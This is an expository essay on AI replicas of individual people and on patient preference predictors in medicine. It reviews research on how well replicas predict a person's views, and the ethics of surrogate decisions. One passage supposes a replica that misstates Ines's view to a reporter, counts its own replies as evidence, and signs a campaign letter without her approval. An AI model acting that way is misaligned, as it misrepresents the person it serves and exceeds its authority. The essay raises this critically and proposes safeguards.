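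**Silence.** An unanswered invitation may mean that Ines didn't want to go, that she never saw it, or that she said yes by phone. More unanswered invitations don't help if all three explanations predict the same silence. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove that if two possible worlds produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Their ideal system returns "unresolved" in such cases, which they distinguish from a decision to postpone, since the person may not want that either. Ines could resolve much of the ambiguity by answering one question: "If you haven't replied after a week, what does that usually mean?" Call records would resolve some of the rest.

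**Changed views.** Ines's article on the tax is several years old, and the email about her doubts is from last year. The email isn't automatically the better guide just because it's newer, since it may reflect a passing mood. The archive needs to record when something happened separately from when someone wrote it down, as Alpay and Alpay do. Otherwise a speech Ines gave this spring about what she believed as a student could be mistaken for her current opinion. For views that matter, she could mark the old statement "still true", "true with changes" or "no longer my view", and date the mark. Giving a model more of her history may not be enough. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists out-of-date preferences among the failures of models that had access to a user's history, and concludes that judging the evidence is a bigger bottleneck than getting it.

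A replica can mistake its own past statements for evidence of what the person thinks. If the replica guesses that Ines still supports the tax and tells a reporter so, the reply goes into her sent mail. When it later searches her mail for her view, it finds that reply and treats it as new support for its guess. If a weekly summary repeats the claim, it finds the claim twice. Alpay and Alpay propose recording what each item derives from, so that five summaries of one message still count as one source.

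They also compared labelling such material with removing it. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, answered yes-or-no questions about 32 invented cases, such as whether someone had given permission for something. It answered each question twice, with the options in both orders, for a total of 64 answers. The researchers then added summaries that contradicted the original record. When the summaries were clearly labelled as written by an assistant, correct answers fell from 45 to 34 with one summary and to 32, no better than chance, with five copies. When a filter removed the summaries first, the score stayed at 45 because the model received the same text as before. A model this weak shows little about how a current one would treat labels, but filtering doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

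Filtering Ines's sent mail would miss a colleague's message that says "as you told the paper on Tuesday". It would also come too late if the company had already trained the replica on answers it had written itself. Ines might come home, find that the replica has signed the campaign's letter, and be too busy to object. The replica would then be wrong to count this as the first letter she had signed for a campaign group. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar mistake, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The office can prevent the replica's mistake by marking the signature as the replica's and leaving it out of the evidence until Ines has said whether she would have signed.

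## How closely today's replicas match their person

Even an archive with none of these faults helps only if a language model can use it to predict one particular person. Researchers have tested this with surveys, economic games, chats and simulated meetings. Their results seem to conflict, largely because the tests define success differently, and a replica can answer many questions correctly just by knowing what most people would say. *Individual fidelity* is how well a replica predicts the ways its person differs from the average person. Ines needs it because a reporter who wanted the average view of a sugar tax could look up a poll.

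### Interviews, retrieval and fine-tuning

The simplest way to build a replica is to put information about the person into a model's prompt and tell the model to answer as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with interviews. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking set questions about their lives and opinions and adding its own follow-ups. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. Survey answers can go into the prompt too.

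An archive like Ines's may be too long for a prompt, and most of it has nothing to do with any given question. With *retrieval*, software searches the archive for the few passages closest to the question and adds only those to the prompt. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on the person's writing, so it tends to write like them even without retrieved passages. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every replica is incomplete.

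Which aspects of a person a replica misses depends partly on how it is built. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods using about 72,000 of one volunteer's private messages, spanning ten years, and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter most. Retrieval and a related memory system helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. People who knew the volunteer ranked combinations of the two approaches highest.

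One of their examples shows why it is risky to judge a replica by how natural it sounds. Asked about films and TV shows, the fine-tuned version gave a short, casual answer about mysteries and science fiction. The retrieval version named action and fantasy, and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*. The combined version named mostly science fiction, like *Interstellar*. All three answers are plausible, but they describe slightly different tastes.

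Wording matters much less when the aim is to predict survey answers. When Park and colleagues replaced each interview with a bullet-point summary, removing the person's way of speaking, the replicas kept 91% of the advantage that full interviews had over basic demographic facts. Removing a random 80% of the interview still left 74% of that advantage. More material also stopped helping in Guo and colleagues' message archive. Their best replica's replies overlapped more with the volunteer's real ones as it was given older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then slightly less.

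### What the 85% figure measured

The best-known result about replicas comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, which used GPT-4o in 2024. Their replicas reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) explains that the 85% is a ratio, not the share of answers the replicas got right, and that replicas given only demographic facts scored about 70% on the same measure.

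Comparing replicas with people's own consistency is sensible, since a replica can't reasonably be expected to match an answer that the person changes two weeks later. But the ratio makes it easy to overlook how much a predictor can get right without knowing anything about the person. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the replicas with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and tested them on 150 questions after removing any that overlapped with the interview. The last column of the table divides each score by people's own consistency of 79.5%.

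| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the person's | Share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Replica with demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Replica with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Replica with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75% on this test, so only the part of a replica's score above 75% measures how well it matches its particular person. The replicas did well by that measure, and the best of them covered about two-thirds of the gap between 75% and the rate at which people repeat their own answers.

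The interviews contained the answers to about one question in ten, given in replies to different questions. They also gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. The replicas did best on people's background and work, where they matched 80% of answers using the interview alone, and worst on confidence in institutions, where they matched 61%.

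The interviews didn't help the replicas predict what people did with money. Participants also played five economic games with real stakes, in which they made choices such as how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the replicas with interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predictions that used the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change. This is a reason for caution about request D, because the partner university wants a decision from Ines, not an opinion.

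Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that simulates human behaviour with AI, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data before the company existed but made the later revisions afterwards.

### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested replicas on questions much less closely related to the information the replicas were given. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, including their attitudes to hiring algorithms and whether they would share a particular article. Replicas running on GPT-4.1, each with all of their person's earlier answers in the prompt, then answered the same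 questions.

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the replica's answer was to the person's. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the replica chose 6, it was off by one step out of a possible six and scored 0.833. The replicas averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and a model given just 14 demographic facts scored 0.746. The hundreds of other answers given to the replicas therefore added 0.002 to the demographic score, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

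They also checked whether people who gave higher answers to a question had replicas that gave higher answers too. A correlation of 1 would mean the replicas' answers rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean no relationship. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographic facts alone, so the extra data helped tell people apart, but only a little. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across all the questions one person answered. A replica can do well on that measure by predicting which questions nearly everyone agrees with.

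Peng and colleagues found that their replicas were too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, and had political biases. They were also more rational than real people. Zhang and Ma (2026) found an example of this excess rationality when they tested DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in a standard scenario that tests whether they judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. The replicas refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. A replica of Ines with this fault would act more reasonably than she does, whether or not she wanted it to.

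Some of these problems have become smaller. In Park and colleagues' newer tests, replicas given only demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. Replicas given interviews and surveys agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. But the interviews and surveys did not make the replicas less rational in the economic games.

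### Splitting an answer into four parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, offer the clearest way to separate knowledge of a person from knowledge of people. They split each answer into parts that add up to the whole. Suppose Ines rates three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average person's answer | Ines's general tendency | Her stance on this item | Noise | Ines's answer |
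|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should tax sugary drinks | 50 | +5 | +30 | −3 | 82 |
| Schools should ban vending machines | 60 | +5 | −25 | +4 | 44 |
| Public letters do some good | 55 | +5 | −5 | +2 | 57 |

Her general tendency is how much higher or lower she answers than other people overall, so it is the same in each row. Her stance on an item is the remaining part that is specific to her and that statement, such as her unusual enthusiasm for the tax. Noise is whatever would change if she answered again next month, perhaps because she was in a different mood or read the statement differently.

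A replica that gave the average answer to each question would answer 50, 60 and 55. It would miss by 32, 16 and 2, or about 17 points on average, and so score 0.83 on Peng and colleagues' measure of accuracy. Yet its answers would reflect nothing specific to Ines, such as her support for the tax or her opposition to banning vending machines.

Ahn and colleagues compared this kind of average answer with published replicas on four public datasets, and the average was more accurate in all four, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. On Peng and colleagues' data, for example, it scored 76.9 and the GPT-4.1 replicas scored 75.8. The other datasets involved GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3 and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B. (To keep the comparison fair, the average for each person left out that person's own answer.)

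The researchers then subtracted the average from every answer and checked how well the replicas predicted the remaining differences between people. In Peng and colleagues' data, the replicas accounted for 4.4% of the variation in these differences. That small amount reflected information specific to each person, because it almost disappeared when the researchers swapped the predictions between people.

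Noise, such as Ines's mood on the day, explains only part of what the replicas miss. Twin-2K-500 asked people some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable. People's stances on particular items made up 54.8 points of that, and their general tendencies made up the other 6.4. The GPT-4.1-mini replicas recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only about a tenth of the item-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the item-specific part.

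So it matters a great deal whether Ines has faced the same question before. Her article is close to an earlier answer to request A, and her dozen extensions are close to earlier answers to request D. Her archive has nothing comparable for yesterday's study, so the replica has to infer her stance from what she said about other things, which these replicas did badly.

The tax also has the advantage of being a policy issue, which the replicas predicted better than other subjects. On ten questions about whether people supported particular policies, the replicas recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of item-specific variation, or about a quarter. On the other 29 questions, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, less than 1%. Ahn and colleagues don't know whether the replicas lacked the relevant information for those questions or failed to use it. The records do seem to contain more information than the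 replicas extracted, because a simple statistical model that used the same records, and could also learn from other people's answers to each question, accounted for about two to three times as much of the variation. But Ines's replica couldn't use that method for a study released yesterday, because nobody has answered the question yet.

#### Why fine-tuning can make things worse

Ahn and colleagues could compare a model before and after fine-tuning on people's answers in two datasets. In both, the model recovered less of the item-specific part after fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 fell from 4.3 points to 1.7, and GPT-4.1-mini from 5.7 to 0.5. GPT-4.1's answers became almost as varied as real people's, but it was worse at predicting who would hold which view. Measuring only the range of answers would therefore have made the fine-tuned replicas look better.

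Park and colleagues had the opposite result. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.5-27B raised its accuracy on the General Social Survey from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than the replicas running on Claude Opus 5.5. But their model had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. Another of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons suggests that this matters. One fine-tuned model accounted for 7.6% of the variation in studies it had trained on. In studies it hadn't trained on, it accounted for only 0.7%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning on a thousand people's views on taxes may therefore help a replica answer another question about taxes, but there is little reason to expect it to help with a new topic.

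#### Why the surveys disagree

Park and colleagues' replicas predicted people's answers clearly better than guessing the most common answer would, whereas those in Ahn and colleagues' datasets did worse than guessing the average answer. The newer model explains only part of this difference, since replicas running on GPT-4o scored about four points lower than those running on Claude Opus 5.5. The two groups also scored answers differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Ahn and colleagues mostly measured how far each prediction was from the person's answer, which favours guesses in the middle.

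The most important difference is probably how closely the personal information related to the questions. Park and colleagues' interviews covered people's lives and views on society, and so does the General Social Survey. Their survey prompts were even closer to the questions because they included people's answers to other questions from the same survey. Peng and colleagues' replicas had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests and logic puzzles. Zhang and Ma's results also suggest that relevance matters. Their replicas filled in a personality test nearly as well with a selection of the most relevant earlier answers as with everything available. An hour of asking Ines how she judges new studies would probably help her replica with request B more than another five years of her email.

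### Passing for someone

For a replica, sounding like Ines is a different skill from predicting what she thinks, and much easier to notice. Brunet distinguishes resemblance to a particular person from general human-likeness, which a made-up character can also have. People who have never met Ines can only really judge how human her replica seems.

Guo and colleagues put 60 questions to a volunteer and several replicas of that person, then asked people to rank the replies by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile. The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any replica's, but the strangers preferred some of the replicas' replies to the real ones. The study used one volunteer and a small model, so a better replica might fool the friends too. A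 reporter who has never met Ines is like the strangers, and won't notice when her replica gets her wrong.

In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues let judges chat with two partners at once, which is harder to fake than a single reply. Their system combined prompting with retrieval from the author's messages. In 20 rounds, friends and colleagues had to tell the system from the author. In ten more, the author didn't take part, and the judge chatted with the system and with a friend of the author who was pretending to be the author. The judge picked the system as the real author in seven of those ten rounds.

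Neither that result nor the 13 of 20 for the real author is distinguishable from chance. If the judges had been guessing at random, results at least that lopsided would have turned up about a third of the time over ten rounds and about a quarter over twenty. But this doesn't show that the system was as good as the real person, because 13 of 20 is also compatible with judges who can pick out the author four times in five.

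These chats were also short, and the rules discouraged personal questions. Rounds of the Personal Imitation Game lasted ten minutes at most. In *IMPersona* (2025), a similar test, people had three minutes to decide whether they were talking to someone they knew or to an AI. A friend who worked with the replica for a month would have many more chances to catch a mistake.

Multiple-choice tests avoid some of these problems by asking a model to pick the real reply out of four. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used replies from social media posts, private chats and characters in novels. GPT-5 chose correctly 71.2% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 76.2%, against 25% for guessing. On a smaller set that people also tried, GPT-5 scored 60% and the people's majority vote scored 66%. Models were best at matching vocabulary and opinions, and worst at matching tone and remembering things the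 person had said before. Recognising Ines's reply among four is easier than writing it, though. When models had to write a reply themselves and another model judged which of the options it most resembled, GPT-5 scored 48.5%.

### Replicas that meet people

A person's replica might be able to hold a conversation for them without being able to judge how it went. In November 2026, Ye, Chen and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* They used recordings of video calls between strangers, who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. They built replicas of 710 people from their other calls, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and had the replicas of each pair meet four times. Then they compared the replicas' ratings with those the two people had given after their real call.

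A model's ratings based on the simulated conversations had a correlation of 0.277 with how much the real people liked each other. The correlation was 0.321 when the model used the real conversations, and 0.242 for a statistical model based on questionnaires. Adding people's past ratings of other partners to the questionnaires raised the correlation to 0.330, so old ratings were at least as useful as sending a replica. But the simulated conversations still contained some information that the old ratings lacked.

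In a follow-up experiment, fine-tuning the replicas on people's speech to make them sound more like their owners lowered the correlation from 0.277 to 0.129. The share of conversations in which the replicas repeated whole sentences rose from 6% to 74%. This particular method may have been a bad one, but the result is a warning for anyone trying to improve a replica by changing how it speaks.

The replicas were much worse at judging for a particular person. When Ye and colleagues asked which member of a pair had liked the other more, the replicas were right only 53% to 54% of the time, about as good as a coin toss. They also rated their partners too low, at about 4.4 out of 7 where people gave 6.0. Telling a replica its owner's average past rating raised its scores to 5.7, but its ratings mostly stayed close to that average. When the researchers gave it someone else's average instead, its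 ratings no longer tracked its owner's at all.

Ye and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to combine the replicas' impressions with people's past ratings. This seemed to help, raising the correlation with each person's own ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance. For Ines, the comparable worry is that a replica would handle a polite call with the campaign well but misjudge whether she would want anything more to do with it.

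*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a model can work out someone's personality from what they post. GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral were given people's Facebook posts and filled in a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers, and longer extracts didn't reliably help. The models did best for people near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes.

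They also gave the models people's actual personality scores in place of the posts. GPT-4 could turn these into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so its main difficulty was probably in inferring personality from the posts. All four models are old, and newer ones may do this better. But middling answers are a problem for a replica because they most misrepresent people at the extremes. If Ines is unusually blunt, a replica that makes her only slightly blunt would look accurate on average but miss the trait her colleagues would mention first.

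### From matching a person to having their approval

Almost all of this evidence is about what people would answer, choose or write rather than what they would approve. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring approval. The researchers recruited 20 employees of a large organisation and had OpenAI's o1 read 90 days of each person's meeting transcripts and chats. The model rated each person's communication style on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot", and linked its ratings to examples from their messages.

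Each participant then read workplace scenarios that mentioned their own teams and tools, along with three possible replies in random order. One reply drew on the profile from their messages, one on how they had described themselves in a questionnaire, and one on no personal information. Participants rated how well each reply matched them, from 1 to 5:

| Basis of the reply | Average rating | Ranked first |
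|---|---|---|
| Profile from their messages | 3.33 | 42.5% |
| No personal information | 3.09 | 32.5% |
| Their own description of themselves | 2.95 | 25.0% |

The profile helped, but people usually preferred one of the other replies. Oddly, people's own descriptions of themselves did worst. Unlike the self-descriptions, the profile came with excerpts from people's real messages, which may explain the difference. If so, that is a reason to give Ines's replica examples of her writing as well as a list of her traits.

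The participants' comments also show that people can approve of a replica that doesn't match who they are. One participant's profile reflected the very structured way they wrote at work. They said this was "not really who I am" but was how they wanted to come across, so a replica closer to who they really were would have represented them less well. The profiles also tended to rate people more favorably than they rated themselves, with preciseness 1.7 points higher on a five-point scale. Some people would be happy for a replica to make them sound more precise than they are, and others would find it embarrassing.

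Even this study didn't measure whether people would let a reply go out in their name. The scenarios were hypothetical, and a person might still refuse to send the best of three replies. Accuracy in predicting survey answers is even weaker evidence of whether someone would approve a reply. A replica could predict exactly how strongly Ines supports the tax and then give a reporter a quotation that leaves out the one condition she cares about. It could also be badly wrong about her opinion of yesterday's study and still write a holding reply she would be happy with.

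Before Ines leaves, the press office could directly test how well the replica predicts her approval. It could show her fifty unsent drafts, including some on subjects her archive doesn't cover, have her mark each one "send", "change" or "don't send", and count how often the replica predicted her answer. It would also need to know how other people in her position would mark the same drafts. Nearly any head of an institute would approve a polite note that she is travelling, and most would probably grant a partner a short extension, so a replica that predicts Ines's answers in such cases correctly 98 times out of 100 may have learned very little about her.

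## Medical surrogates and programs that predict patients' choices

Doctors have long had to act for people who can't say what they want. Studies cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* suggest that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when an important decision comes up. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that in American intensive care units, at least 70% of deaths follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life support, and only about 5% of patients can make such decisions themselves. When a patient can't decide, a *surrogate*, usually a close relative, has to decide for them.

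*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with a patient called S, who is 26 and married. Her heart stops, and lack of oxygen severely injures her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue it. S left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

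Ines's press office faces a much milder version of this question whenever it wonders what she would say. Researchers have measured for more than thirty years how well relatives predict patients' choices.

### Instructions, substituted judgment and best interests

Medical ethicists usually rank three standards, and the law in many Western countries follows roughly the same order:

1. If the patient gave instructions while she could still decide, follow them. She may have written an *advance directive*, or said what she wanted during *advance care planning*, in which patients discuss future treatment with professionals.
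2. If she gave no instructions that fit the situation, use *substituted judgment*. The surrogate chooses what she would have chosen, going by her values, her past decisions and her remarks on related subjects.
3. If she was never able to decide for herself, or nobody knows enough about her, choose what is in her *best interests*, meaning what would benefit her most.

The rules for surrogates differ in detail between countries. The United Kingdom, for example, combines substituted judgment with best interests. Surrogates often can't rely on a directive, because most people never write one and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand.

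Instructions come first partly because they are better evidence of what the patient wants. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* takes another reason from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary", meaning that writing one is a way of deciding. If S had written that tube feeding should stop after six months, her husband could still argue that she would have changed her mind, but he would be arguing against a decision she had made. Since she wrote nothing, he and her parents have only conflicting estimates of what she would want.

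Substituted judgment applies only to patients who were once able to decide for themselves. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* discusses a 12-year-old, Hannah, who refuses a heart transplant that doctors think she needs to survive. The real girl the case is based on later accepted a transplant, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. A program might have predicted that, but the paper argues that a forecast of what a child will want later can't support substituted judgment in the adult sense, although it can inform a view of her best interests. The forecast may also help make itself true, because the treatment a child receives affects the adult she becomes.

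### How well relatives predict

Nobody can check a surrogate's prediction against what an unconscious patient wants, so researchers test surrogates' predictions about people who can still answer. They ask each person to imagine an illness, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and on a ventilator, and to say whether they would want a particular treatment. The surrogate separately predicts the person's answer.

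Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' choices, covering 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The same researchers note in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that more than 90% of the scenarios involved a treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had already discussed the patient's wishes did no better than those who hadn't.

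A later synthesis, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), gives a similar median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. It also lists some studies in which discussion did seem to help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, but not going to church was associated with a 34% increase, so neither number should be given much weight. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, reports that the main effect of such discussions may be that surrogates are less likely to say they don't know, which suggests that discussion may make them more willing to answer without making their answers more accurate.

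Even 68% may overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices, for the same reason that survey scores overstate how well replicas do. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on four choices. Surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. The last column shows what they would have scored if they had all predicted the most common answer regardless of the patient.

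| Choice offered to the patient | Surrogates' accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| A standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| An adaptive clinical trial or the drug | 49% | 58% |

In all four cases, the surrogates would have been more accurate if they had simply guessed what most patients want. Their agreement with patients beyond chance, where 1 would be perfect, ranged from 0.18 for the first choice to −0.02 for the last. An adaptive trial changes as its results come in, which is a lot to understand when deciding for someone else. This is one study of one illness, and relatives may know more about wishes that people discuss at home, such as not wanting to live on machines.

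Many surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* mentions a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review that found family members predicted better when researchers specifically told them to use substituted judgment. Surrogates' own values matter too. In October 2026, Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* reported a study in which surrogates' recommendations for patients with dementia seemed to depend partly on their own assumptions about life with dementia.

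Patients' wishes also change. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), most people's preferences about end-of-life care are stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. So even a surrogate who remembers last year's conversation word for word may be wrong about what the patient wants now.

### Whom patients want to decide

A patient might want her daughter to decide for her even if the daughter often guesses wrong about what she would choose. She may trust her daughter's judgment, or think her family should have a say because they will live with the result. She may also want to give her daughter *leeway*, meaning freedom to depart from what the patient said or would have chosen. A surrogate who makes a different choice than the patient would have made may therefore still be doing what the patient asked.

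The number of patients who prioritize involving their family seems to depend on what they know about surrogates. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* cites a finding that only 21.8% still did so after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. That suggests most people value family involvement largely because they expect relatives to know their wishes. For the roughly one in five who still prioritized it, a more accurate decider is no improvement unless the family stays involved. The figure concerns family involvement in general, so it doesn't show how far patients would let relatives depart from a clear instruction.

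People are also fairly open to help from software. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey in which 1,169 people were asked to imagine losing capacity in a car accident. When asked whether they would want a preference predictor to play a part in decisions about their treatment, 78.9% said yes and 15.2% said no. Supporters thought it would make the right treatment more likely or ease the burden on their surrogates.

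*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one liked the idea of a program that predicts patients' choices, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Some interviewees also worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

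### From survey statistics to a model of one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler detailed a plan for a *Patient Preference Predictor* in 2014. Researchers would survey a large number of people about which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, religion and education. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. For S, it might estimate that most young women with her background would not want tube feeding to continue.

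Rid and Wendler considered three roles for this estimate. It could be something for doctors and relatives to discuss, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that applies unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. One later proposal went further and would give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorised surrogate.

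The *Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, or P4, is the 2024 proposal that opens with S's case. It would fine-tune a language model on text by or about one patient. This text could include emails, social media posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, and choices in games that make people trade one value against another. Developers could give the more relevant sources greater weight by training on them more times. If there were too little data from the patient, relatives could answer questions about her. In S's case, the P4 might predict that she would want tube feeding to continue, even if most women like her would not.

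The P4 would also predict how S would want others to make the decision, how certain she would be, and how strongly she would feel. This could show that she cared more about her husband having the last word than about the treatment. But it would be circular to use a P4 to find out whether S would accept one. The proposal's better answer is to ask people in advance whether they want a P4, which data it may use, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views.

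### The main objections

Refolo and colleagues found 16 publications on AI versions of these predictors and counted more arguments against them than for them. The P4's designers answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, April 2026).

#### The patient's own reasons

Rid and Wendler's predictor ran into an objection about the kind of evidence it uses:

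1. To respect S now that she can't decide, others must decide on grounds that she would accept as relevant.
2. The predictor uses facts such as her age and insurance status, which she would not regard as reasons to live or die.
3. So acting on its prediction fails to respect her, even if the prediction is correct.

The P4 is meant to remove the second premise by using S's own words and choices. Critics then objected to the software instead of the data. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting S requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, that this understanding comes from knowing her and her story, and that a language model can't have it.

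Earp and colleagues think this asks for more than people ask of relatives. Suppose Grandpa once said that he wouldn't want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. His family can act on that without knowing why. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to check. It might show, for instance, that a patient called John wrote an email in 1990 about a friend's father who couldn't communicate after a stroke, and that John himself said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

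The reply about Grandpa works because he said something about comas, and his family can pass on his view without understanding it. The reply is less convincing when S never expressed a view and the P4 has to construct one, because the reasons then determine which view to construct. As for John's email, the reason a model writes beside its prediction may not be what produced the prediction, but the email is still useful because his family can read it.

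#### Emails about other things

The next objection accepts that the data are personal but doubts that they are relevant:

1. A P4 is useful only if its data reveal what the patient values in medical treatment.
2. Most of what people write online is about other things, and they often write it to make an impression.
3. So a P4 trained on it will learn how the patient presents herself and little about the treatment she would want.

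Earp and colleagues reply that social media is only one possible source and that patients could exclude it. They cite evidence that some people express themselves more truthfully online than in person, and that these people post more often and more personally, so software might be able to recognise them. They note that people also try to make a good impression during advance care planning. Someone discussing her death in front of her children may stress family and faith and not mention wanting her freedom.

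These points about sincerity are fair, but the relevance of the data is a harder problem. The 2024 proposal supported the P4 with studies in which language models predicted film ratings and survey answers, and acknowledged that it was "no small leap" from there to life-or-death decisions. Replicas did badly on survey questions far from their data, which makes the leap look even larger. A P4 built from an interview about illness and dependence might work well, but one built from ten years of work email probably wouldn't.

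One objection is that people who have to sit through an interview about dying could instead write an advance directive, which the bioethicist Heidi Mertes regards as the simpler tool. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns for directives have had limited success. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes patients more likely to receive the care they want. I think the most promising response, which they credit to their commentators Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, is to have the P4 draft a directive while the patient can still read, correct and sign it.

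 That would turn a prediction into an instruction.

#### Relatives in the room

Other critics worry about what a P4 would do to families:

1. A P4 gives a single answer that sounds authoritative.
2. Exhausted and frightened relatives will find it hard to reject, and doctors may expect them to justify any disagreement.
3. So even a P4 that only advises will take much of the decision away from the family.
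4. Many patients want their family to decide, and families gain something from working through the decision together.

Earp and colleagues would make the P4 optional. If the patient left no wishes about its use, the family could decline to see its output, and people would remain responsible for the decision. They note that doctors already expect relatives to give reasons in a dispute. A prediction that conflicts with a relative's view might even help, by prompting a son to ask whether he is thinking of his mother or of himself. It could also support someone who has always obeyed a domineering parent and now has to decide for them.

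An option to decline a P4 protects less than it seems to, because once a hospital has one, S's parents may wonder why her husband doesn't want to consult it. The risk also depends on which of Rid and Wendler's roles the prediction has, since he could ignore a discussion aid but would have to overcome a strong default. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor used to question relatives or settle their disputes should be demonstrably more accurate than they are. Earp and colleagues concede that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate, but think one that was only as accurate as relatives could still help by being faster, more up to date and available to patients with no family.

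#### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, offers the neatest argument against P4s:

1. Either the patient's data contain evidence of what she would want in this situation, or they don't.
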